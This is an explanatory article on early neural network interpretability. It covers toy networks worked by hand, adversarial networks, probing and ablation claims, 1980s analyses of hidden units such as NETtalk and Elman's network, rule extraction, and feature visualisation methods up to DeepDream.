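# Earlier attempts to see inside neural networks: feature visualisation, layer analysis and AI systems set against each other

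## What does it mean to look inside a neural network, and why is it hard?

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program built from many simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by an automatic training procedure, and only slightly on anything a programmer wrote. Today's AI assistants run on neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

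Researchers have tried to close that gap since the 1980s. Feature visualisation makes pictures of what most strongly activates a chosen part of a network. Attribution maps score each piece of an input by its contribution to an output. Probes are small classifiers that test what information a network holds at a given stage, and related experiments remove stages or compare them. Other researchers have tried to label single elements of a network. Adversarial methods build inputs that fool a network, make one system produce evidence for another to check, or have two AI systems argue before a judge. To test whether these methods work, some researchers have planted a fault in a network and then tried to find it.

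### A network small enough to work by hand

The basic element of a neural network is the unit, also called a neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The unit's output for a given input is its activation. Units that the network computes at the same step form a layer, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

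Here is a complete network with two inputs (x1 and x2), two hidden units (h1 and h2) and one output (y):

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2 × h2

The network has six weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2) and one nonzero bias (−1). When the inputs are 1 and 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. When the inputs are 1 and 0, h1 is 1, h2 is 0, and the output is 1. The network computes "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Two switches that control the same staircase lamp follow this rule.

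A gradient measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in something upstream of it. At the input (1, 1), raising x1 by 0.01 raises both hidden units by 0.01, so the output changes by 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, and the gradient is −1. At (0.4, 0.2), the second hidden unit stays at zero, so the gradient is +1. Raising x1 therefore lowers the output at the first point and raises it at the second, which matters when gradients are used to explain a network. Training also uses gradients. The procedure compares the output with the wanted answer, calculates how the error would change with each weight, adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples.

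The second hidden unit seems easy to interpret, since it is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The first could be a count of the inputs that are on, in which case the network computes "the count, less twice the overlap". Or it could mean "at least one is on", with any value above zero treated as yes, in which case the network computes "at least one, and not both". Both interpretations fit every row of the table below, and we can't choose between them even though we can see all seven numbers.

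The problem is worse in a second network, where g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and the output is g1 + g2.

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Output, first network | g1 | g2 | Output, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing only these four inputs would not distinguish the two networks, but given (2, 0), the first returns 0 and the second returns 2. Situations like this are the reason to look inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that two full-sized models can also give identical answers on a test while one relies on a shortcut that breaks as soon as conditions change.

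The ambiguity also appears in networks that learned their weights by training, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One of their networks computed exclusive or with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They overwrote internal values and checked whether the output changed as it should under a proposed algorithm. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. When the researchers instead started from pieces of the network that could do the task alone, they found many such pieces, and more than one valid interpretation of each. How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. An engineer may be content with any account that predicts the network's behaviour and allows someone to change it. Finding out what the network is really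 doing is harder, and better tools for observing it will not be enough on their own.

### From seven numbers to millions

Neural networks are also hard to understand because of their size. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but describing the trained network takes millions of weights. Researchers can see every weight and run any experiment, yet they still cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording argued that understanding requires compression. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, though the game has 255,168 possible courses of play. No one has a comparable list for Go. Attempts to shrink networks that classify photographs had stalled at around 100,000 adjustable numbers,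 and people could not understand the smaller networks either. The paper suggested that there may be no short description that works, because the visual world is full of detail that cannot be compressed.

That argument is strongest against the hope of a complete account. Sharkey and colleagues set a lower standard. They count someone as understanding a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Partial knowledge can meet that standard, but it is still hard to get, partly because the obvious pieces to study are often the wrong ones. A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more features than they have units (the superposition hypothesis).

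The pieces also differ from one kind of network to another. In an image classifier, the input layer holds red, green and blue values for every pixel, and the output layer holds a probability for each label. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) explains that the layers in between run the same set of detectors at every position in the image. A hidden layer's activations therefore form a block of numbers with two dimensions for position and a third for the detector, or channel. A "unit" in such a network often means a whole channel.

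A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Most current models are transformers, a design from 2017. Each layer has two stages. Attention moves information between positions, and then a small network, built much like the toy above, transforms the list at each position separately. Both stages add their results to the existing list instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token.

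### Two networks in competition

Some interpretability methods borrow a part from a different kind of system, one that makes images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the real training images and not from the generator. The inventors compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. A single score governs the game:

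V = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random lists z

Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, V is about −0.21. If it cannot tell them apart and gives every image 0.5, V is −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that against the best possible discriminator, the lowest V the generator can reach is −log 4, and that it reaches this only when its images follow the same distribution as the real ones.

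The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and training was harder in practice. Early in training, the discriminator gives poor images such a low probability of being real that the generator's gradient nearly vanishes. To counter this, the inventors trained the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which leaves the target of the game unchanged. A generator that trains too long without updates to the discriminator can also collapse, producing the same image from many different lists of numbers.

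The game reveals nothing about how either network works, because the discriminator classifies only finished images. It is useful for interpretability because it trains the generator to turn a list of numbers into something resembling a natural image. Researchers could then search for a list that produces an image with a chosen effect on another network.

### Four claims that sound alike

The statement that a network "represents" a property and reasons with it combines at least four claims. A researcher who finds that some part of a network goes up and down with a recognisable property may be tempted to make them all at once. A tiny network from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows the differences between them. It takes three whole numbers and returns their sum. Of its three hidden units, the first adds the first two inputs, the second adds all three, and the third copies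 the last input. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden activations are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The property of interest is the sum of the first two inputs, here 5.

The weakest claim is that a part of the network correlates with the property. The second unit meets this standard, since a larger sum of the first two inputs tends to go with a larger total. If the three inputs vary independently over the same range, the correlation is 0.82. But no one can recover the 5 from the 9 alone.

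A stronger claim is that the information is present. The first unit holds the 5 exactly, so a probe reading that unit would be right every time. The more computation the probe does itself, the less impressive this is. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, cite what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough classifier may identify objects from retinal activity, but that does not mean the retina recognises objects.

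Observation alone cannot show whether the network uses the information. That requires an intervention, the simplest of which is ablation, which means setting a part's activation to zero, or to its average value, and running the network again to see what changes. If the first unit of the adding network is set to zero, the output is still 9, so the network does not use the sum of the first two inputs even though it can be read from that unit. If the second unit is set to zero, the output drops to 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from brains. Researchers could decode an object's category from broad stretches of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

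The strongest claim is that someone knows the steps from input to output. The ablation shows that the second unit matters, but not what it does. The output would also have dropped to 0 if that unit only passed on a total computed elsewhere in the network. The adding network's weights rule this out, because they show that the unit receives all three inputs directly. In a large network, a researcher has to state what operation a part performs, predict what a particular disturbance should and should not change, and then check both predictions. Ivanova and colleagues give an example of how skipping these steps can mislead researchers. Deleting information about parts of speech from an early layer of a language network harms its performance, even if the layers that process parts of speech come much later.

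Ablation can also make a part seem more or less important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song region disrupted singing at once, but birds that permanently lost the region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had also disrupted circuits downstream. In artificial networks, ablation can instead understate a part's importance, because later parts sometimes make up for the missing one, by an amount that varies with the input.

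Researchers who know all this still mix up the claims when they write. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with what the methods behind them could support. In roughly half, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method justified. In a typical case, researchers changed a component, observed an effect, and wrote that the component "encodes" something. The figure is rough, because language models did most of the coding of the claims and the share ranges from 47% to 54% depending on how one treats stock phrases. It also measures only how results are worded, so an overstated claim may still rest on a sound result.

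### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

The adding network adds all three numbers in one step. A natural but false explanation is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. This explanation predicts every output correctly, and probes seem to support it, since one hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers and another holds the third.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. Their worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Asking people whether explanations help them does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random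 meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg, however, wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails to match the network's behaviour. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

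## How did researchers study small networks before deep learning?

In the mid-1980s a researcher could print all the weights entering a hidden layer on one page and look for patterns by eye. Hidden layers had only just become practical to train. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described back-propagation, which calculates the gradients needed for training by working backwards from the output layer. The researcher does not specify what the hidden units should respond to. Sanger, at MIT, wrote that hidden units are often hard to analyse because back-propagation imposes no particular structure on the solution, and he listed this among the method's three major problems.

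Researchers looked inside several networks of roughly this size:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry detector (1986) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Family trees (1986) | 36 | 30, in three layers | 24 |
| NETtalk, reading aloud (1987) | 203 | 80 | 26 |
| Sonar classifier (1988) | 60 | up to 24 | 2 |
| Next-word predictor (1990) | 31 | 150 | 31 |

The symmetry detector is the one case where the explanation is complete, accounting for all 64 possible inputs. Its output should turn on when a row of six on-off inputs reads the same in both directions. In the trained network, the weights from mirror-image positions to each of the two hidden units are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row sends each hidden unit a total of zero. A negative bias then keeps both hidden units off, and a positive bias turns the output on. The weights on each side of the middle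 have sizes of about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, a ratio of 1:2:4. Because of this ratio, each of the eight possible half-rows gives a different sum, as with binary digits, and only its mirror image can cancel it. The second hidden unit has the same weights as the first with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical row turns on one of the two, which switches the output off.

### Reading weights by eye

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two identical family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to turn on the output units for everyone who fitted, in this case Colin's two aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input gave no information about which people were similar. The 24 person inputs fed into just six hidden units.

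Hinton drew each of the six units as a block of rectangles, one for every person. White rectangles showed positive weights, black ones showed negative weights, and the area showed the weight's size. The top row held the English people, with their Italian counterparts directly below. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians, while most of the other units did not encode nationality. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties was explicit in the training examples.

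None of the six units encoded a person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The likely reason is that words such as "aunt" and "nephew" already fix the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six units that received the relationship was devoted to the sex of the answer. Hinton noted that a gender-neutral relationship such as "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to encode the first person's sex. The units' representations therefore depended on which questions the experimenter chose.

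Hinton's tests gave some evidence that the network used these features. He trained it on 100 of the 104 facts in the two trees and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another. In every test case shown, it also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, as one would expect if both trees shared the same hidden units. But four facts are very few, and the weight diagrams cover only the first step of the computation, not how the later layers combined a person with a relationship.

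Hinton had also adjusted the training to make the diagrams easier to read. After each update, the procedure shrank every weight by 0.2%, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. This "weight decay" amounts to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Replacing one weight w with two weights of w/2 halves the penalty, because (w/2)² + (w/2)² = w²/2. Two units therefore sometimes developed nearly the same weights and shared one function, so even in a tiny network, one unit did not always correspond to one feature.

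Gorman and Sejnowski applied the approach to real measurements in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988). Their network had to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a similarly shaped rock. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, a benchmark description maintained by Scott Fahlman, describes the data and results. There were 208 echoes, each represented by 60 numbers, and each number gave the energy in a particular frequency band over a certain period. When the training and test sets had a balanced mix of angles, a network without hidden units classified 73.1% of the test echoes correctly. Three hidden units raised this to 87.6% and twelve to 90.4%, while 24 did no better. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97%, though they may have heard information missing from the 60 numbers.

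A network with three hidden units and fewer than 200 weights thus achieved most of the gain. Each input weight also corresponded to a known frequency band, so researchers could read a unit's weights as a description of an echo. Gorman and Sejnowski identified signal features that the hidden units extracted and related these features to the patterns of weights.

### Grouping patterns of activation

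Reading weights one unit at a time worked less well in NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, fed it seven letters at a time and trained it to give the sound of the middle one. The version they analysed had 18,629 weights and chose the right sound 95% of the time on 1,000 common words. Each input strongly activated about a fifth of its 80 hidden units. A few units had a clear role (one responded only to vowels), but most were involved in more than one spelling-to-sound pattern.

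Sejnowski and Rosenberg studied the whole hidden layer. They took 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", and averaged each hidden unit's activation over every occurrence of a pairing. This gave each pairing a list of 80 numbers, one per hidden unit. Hierarchical clustering then joined the most similar lists into groups, and joined those groups until they formed a single tree. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Within the vowels, the next division was by letter, while the consonants were grouped more by sound.

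The researchers repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details. The researchers could not match any unit in one network with a unit that did the same job in another. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that a network's stable properties are found in groups of units, and suggested that the same might be true of brains.

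A cluster tree also reflects the choices of the person who makes it. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, analysed a version of NETtalk that had a separate output unit for each sound, whereas the earlier version had described sounds by features such as voicing and tongue height. Rosenberg also averaged over sounds instead of letter-sound pairings. The main split between vowels and consonants reappeared, but the finer pattern was almost reversed, with vowels now grouped by tongue position and consonants mostly by the letter that usually spells them.

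The vowel result looked impressive because this version had been given no information about the tongue. The network's mistakes also supported the result, since it tended to confuse vowels that were close in these respects. But Rosenberg then found that much of this structure was already present in the way English spells its vowels. The network had picked up a real regularity, but a simple tally of letters against sounds would have shown much of it.

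Jeffrey Elman studied word order in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) by training a network to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences built from 29 words. The network was recurrent, meaning that at each step 150 "context" units fed the hidden layer its own previous activations, so a prediction could depend on earlier words. As in the family-tree network, the input code gave no clue to meaning or grammar. The network could not predict every word exactly, because many words can follow an opening such as "the woman smashes", but its outputs came close to the true probabilities of the possible next words.

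Elman averaged the network's hidden activations for each of 29 words over all the word's appearances, then clustered the averages into a tree. The tree separated nouns from verbs. It divided verbs by whether they took an object, and nouns into animate and inanimate, with further groups for humans, animals, food and breakable things. Elman then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", in a fresh set of sentences and ran those sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" appeared in the tree where "man" had been.

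A footnote in the paper weakens some of this evidence. Tony Plate had pointed out to Elman that hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words. Words of the same class follow similar words, so their average activations would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. The zog test cannot rule this out, because "zog" appeared in exactly the contexts where "man" would have. As a check, Elman recommended clustering the activations for individual occurrences to see whether each was closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of different words.

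Interpretation is easier to check when the right answer is known in advance. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained Elman's type of network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a fixed diagram of which symbol may follow which. The network could learn to recognise valid strings perfectly. Clustering the hidden activations showed that they encoded the parts of the path so far that mattered for predicting the next symbol.

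### Turning a network into rules

Other researchers wanted a description that people could read and apply without the network. They used rule extraction, which turns a trained network into if-then statements or a decision tree (a sequence of questions leading to an answer).

Suppose a hidden unit has five yes-or-no inputs with weights of 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1, and a bias of −5, and that it turns on when its total is above zero. Any three of the first four inputs turn it on, because their weights add up to at least 5.9. Any two add up to at most 4.2 even with the fifth input, which is too little. Ordinary if-then rules would describe this in four statements, one for each set of three inputs. It can also be written as a single statement: the unit is on if at least 3 of these 4 inputs are on.

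Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik presented a method for extracting such "M-of-N" rules in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993). The method sorts the weights entering each unit into groups of similar size and replaces each weight with its group's average. It then discards groups that cannot affect whether the unit turns on, retrains the biases to compensate, and writes out a rule for each unit. In the example, the first four weights all become 2.0 and the fifth is discarded. Towell and Shavlik tested the method on DNA problems, including finding promoters, the sites where a cell starts to read a gene. The rules were nearly as accurate as the networks they were extracted from.

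These networks suited the method unusually well because their designers had built them from rules written by experts. Many hidden units therefore had names before training began, and the method assumed that training would not change their meanings much. It also required units that were almost fully on or fully off.

Mark Craven and Shavlik avoided these requirements with TREPAN, which they described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). TREPAN ignores the hidden units and uses only the labels the network gives to inputs. It grows a decision tree whose tests can take the M-of-N form. When too few training examples reach a branch, it generates artificial inputs and uses the network to label them. It first extends the branch where the tree and the network disagree on the most examples.

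Craven and Shavlik measured success by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network give the same answer:

fidelity = (test inputs where tree and network agree) ÷ (all test inputs)

Fidelity is different from accuracy, because a good description of a network has to reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. If a network answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a tree agrees with it on 95, the tree could be right on anywhere from 85 to 95 of them, depending on whether the five disagreements fall on the network's correct answers or its mistakes.

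A tree with high fidelity predicts the network's answers on inputs like those it was tested on, but the network may reach those answers in a different way. Even a tree with perfect fidelity may therefore not be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

### Why the methods did not scale

Hinton's diagram of the six person units shows 144 weights. At that rate, NETtalk would need about 130 diagrams. AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 helped start the deep learning boom, has roughly 60 million weights and would need more than 400,000. Rosenberg had already warned in 1987 that direct inspection becomes difficult or impossible with hundreds of hidden units. Clustering scales better, and researchers later returned to reading a whole layer's activations at once with probes, which test for a chosen property directly. The finding that most NETtalk units served several regularities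 also came up again in work on superposition.

Researchers also chose the early networks' inputs by hand. A weight in the family-tree network corresponded to a named person, and one in the sonar network to a frequency band. In an image classifier, the first weights correspond to pixels, and those in deeper layers connect units that have no names. A black-and-white diagram of such weights has no labels to help readers interpret it, which is one reason researchers turned to making images that activate a unit strongly. The 1980s researchers also usually knew what to look for, whereas nobody has a list of the classes that a network might learn from millions of photographs. Elman's sentence generator, for example, contained 13 word classes, so a tree that recovered nouns, verbs and breakable objects was easy to recognise as a success.

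An extracted rule about thousands of individual pixels explains little even if it is correct, and the number of rules can grow very quickly. A unit that turns on when at least 10 of 20 inputs are on needs 184,756 ordinary if-then rules. One M-of-N rule can replace them all, but only when the weights are nearly equal. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path can have more than a million endpoints. Cutting the tree back makes it readable, but its predictions then differ from the network's more often. Later methods kept TREPAN's basic idea of fitting a simple model to a network's behaviour, but only around a single input rather than for the whole network.

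## How do you draw what a part of a network responds to?

The first-layer weights of an image network can be displayed as small pictures, which usually show edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Weights in later layers do not correspond to pixels, so researchers find or make images that strongly activate a chosen unit, channel or layer.

### Sorting real photographs

The simplest method is to run many photographs through a network, record how strongly each one activates a chosen unit, and look at the top few. It can be hard to tell which property of these photographs the unit responds to. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, where the unit could be responding to the mower or to the grass.

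In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) projected activations back onto the pixels to sketch what in a photograph had produced them. Their network was an eight-layer variant of AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The projection starts from one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer. One of these operations, pooling, keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood and discards its position. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recorded the positions as the network processed the photograph, and used them to put the values back in the right places during the projection. At each layer they also set negative values to zero and applied the weights in reverse.

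For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine patches that activated it most strongly beside the nine sketches. In one fifth-layer channel, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the sketches showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. As a check, they moved a grey square across some photographs. The channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the sketch.

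The sketches also helped improve the network. They showed that AlexNet's first layer had few detectors for patterns of medium fineness, and that its second layer contained artefacts because the first-layer detectors moved across the image in steps of four pixels. Zeiler and Fergus made the detectors smaller and halved the step, and the network then classified images more accurately.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that the projection is almost the same calculation as a gradient. Both describe one activation on one photograph, and they differ only at the ReLU steps. The gradient calculation blocks the returning signal at units that were off when the network processed the photograph, while the projection blocks it wherever it is negative.

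Sorting also hides whatever falls outside the top few images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced a tool that displays every channel's activations live while the user moves objects in front of a webcam. One fifth-layer channel responded to human, cat and lion faces, although "face" was not one of the network's 1,000 classes. The top nine photographs for another channel were all of dogs' faces, but the live display showed that it also responded to flowers on a blanket.

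### Making an image from nothing

Researchers can also build an image to suit the unit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called this activation maximisation. In its general form, the method looks for

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the activation it produces, and R(x) is a penalty for properties that real images rarely have. "Argmax" means the x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. The search uses gradients, as training does, but changes the pixels instead of the weights.

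Suppose a unit has two input pixels and the activation a = 3x1 − x2, where zero is average brightness and negative values are darker. The penalty is half the sum of the squared pixel values. The search starts at x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.2, where the activation is 0.1. The activation's gradient there is (3, −1) and the penalty's is (0.1, 0.2), so subtracting the second from the first gives the search direction, (2.9, −1.2). A step of one tenth of that size gives x1 = 0.39 and x2 = 0.08, and the activation rises to 1.09. Repeated steps bring the pixels towards (3, −1), where the two gradients are equal, whereas without the penalty the pixel values would keep moving away from zero without limit.

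In the first layer, the final image has the same values as the unit's weights, so activation maximisation shows nothing more than a display of the weights would, as Erhan and colleagues pointed out. In deeper layers, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recalculate it at every step, and different starting points may lead to different results.

Erhan and colleagues tested this on networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. After each step, they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the training images instead of subtracting a penalty. They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. For some third-layer units of the digit networks, the search produced shapes resembling digits. But with 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starting images no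 longer led to similar patterns, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple.

Simonyan and colleagues nevertheless applied it to a large ImageNet classifier, using a penalty on the sum of the squared pixel values. They maximised the score for a class, such as a breed of dog, and the resulting images showed several recognisable aspects of the class at once. They used the raw score of a class rather than its probability because the probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. If two classes have scores of 5 and 4, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second score to 0 raises this to 99%, although the first score has not changed.

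### Where the noise comes from

Without a strong penalty, activation maximisation on a large network mostly produces fine, high-contrast noise that activates the unit far more than any photograph does. Noise can do this partly because an image has so many pixels. Yosinski and colleagues made images 227 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, so each image contained 154,587 numbers. If changing each number by one brightness level added 0.01 to the activation, changing them all would add more than 1,500, and a person might barely notice the difference.

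That does not explain why the noise is so fine. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively hypothesised that the cause lies in the first layer. In photographs, broad patterns are stronger than fine ones. Across many photographs, the mean activation was 90 for the five detectors of the broadest patterns and 5.4 for the five detectors of the finest. To influence a second-layer unit equally, the fine detectors would need weights about 17 times as large. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would push fine patterns into the image about 17 times as hard.

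In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) identified another likely cause of the noise. Pooling, and detectors that move several pixels at a time, pass more gradient to some pixels than to their neighbours, which leaves a chequerboard pattern. They added that nobody fully understood the noise.

### Making fine patterns expensive or fragile

One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used such a penalty, called total variation. If the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. A gradual ramp of 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 has a penalty of ⅓, so the method also softens sharp edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that squaring the differences removed isolated spikes but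 left the images looking washed out.

Blurring the image between steps has a similar effect. Yosinski and colleagues combined it with three other adjustments. One shrank all pixel values slightly, another blanked faint pixels, and the third blanked pixels that contributed little to the activation. The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by looking at the results. The images were much easier to recognise, but the researchers had selected the settings for this.

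Randomly shifting, rotating and resizing the image suppresses noise without penalising edges. If stripes one pixel wide move by one pixel, every light stripe lands where a dark one was. A gradient that strengthens the stripes at one position therefore weakens them at the next, and over many random shifts these effects cancel out. A dog's ear looks almost the same after a shift of one pixel, so the gradients that build it add up. At each step, Olah and colleagues moved the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels.

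Olah and colleagues also changed the quantities that the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The program adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the pixels, in units that match how strong that wave usually is in photographs. Suppose a broad wave is usually ten times as strong as a fine one, and the network's response is equally sensitive to equal changes in either. One unit of the broad wave changes the image ten times as much, so its gradient is also ten times as large. Plain gradient ascent therefore moves the broad wave 100 times as far. They treated colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together.

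This change, called a decorrelated basis, still allows every possible image and doesn't alter which one is best, but it makes fine noise build up slowly. The images improved and formed faster. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only sped up the search or also led it to different images. They stopped each search after 2,560 steps, though longer runs kept raising the activation, so the published images do not reach the true maximum.

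### Letting another network supply the realism

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the hand-designed penalties with an image generator, trained partly with the adversarial method that Goodfellow and colleagues invented. The generator received 4,096 activations from the sixth layer of a close copy of AlexNet and had to reconstruct the photograph that produced them. Training rewarded it for matching the photograph's pixels and the activations the photograph produced in another layer, and for making images that a discriminator could not tell from real ones.

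Nguyen and colleagues then froze the generator, G, and searched for a list of 4,096 numbers, y, that maximised

a(G(y)) − 0.005 × (the length of y)

Gradients run from the chosen unit back through the image and the generator to the list of numbers. The search can reach only images that the generator can draw, so it cannot fill the picture with arbitrary noise. The researchers also kept each number within its normal range for photographs. The images of classes such as "candle" looked almost real. The image for "lawn mower" included grass, which the researchers took as evidence that the unit had learned to use it.

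The grass could have come from the generator instead of the network under study, because the generator had also learned from ImageNet, where lawn mowers usually stand on grass. Olah and colleagues warned that this method gives the most photorealistic images but may leave their source unclear. The generator also produced worse images for two other designs, GoogLeNet and ResNet, than for the type of network it had learned from, and it drew faces poorly when visualising hidden layers. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so activation strength cannot show whether an image is informative.

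### Rebuilding a photograph from a layer

With a different target, the same kind of search can show what a whole layer retains. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph through a copy of AlexNet and saved all the activations in one layer. Starting from noise, they then looked for an image x that minimised

‖Φ(x) − Φ0‖² + R(x)

where Φ0 is the saved list of activations, Φ(x) is the list for the new image, and the first term adds up the squared differences between them.

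Images rebuilt from the first five layers were faithful to the photograph, though increasingly blurred. Those from the next layers showed similar parts in a different arrangement. A photograph of a flamingo, for example, became several flamingos or pieces of flamingo at different positions and sizes. All these images produced nearly the same activations as the original, so by that stage the network had lost most of the information about where things were and how many there were. Even images rebuilt from the 1,000 class scores contained some recognisable elements of the photograph. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to rebuild the images and recovered colours and rough outlines from the class probabilities alone.

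Much of the realism here also came from the penalty. With a strong penalty, the scores of images rebuilt from class scores differed from the target scores by an average of 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs' scores. A weak penalty reduced this difference to 5.3%, but images made with much weaker penalties hardly resembled photographs. A successful rebuild also doesn't show that later layers use the information.

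### DeepDream and the order of the layers

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) introduced the variant that became famous as DeepDream. It can start from an ordinary photograph, and it maximises the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer. The gradient of a square is twice the activation, so a unit with an activation of 5 receives five times the push of one with an activation of 1. Whatever the layer already detects faintly in a cloud or a rock becomes stronger with each step, until the picture fills with patterns the network has learned. Mordvintsev told Artnome (2018) that the idea grew out of an attempt to make a network add detail to photographs, which produced a different kind of detail than Mordvintsev expected.

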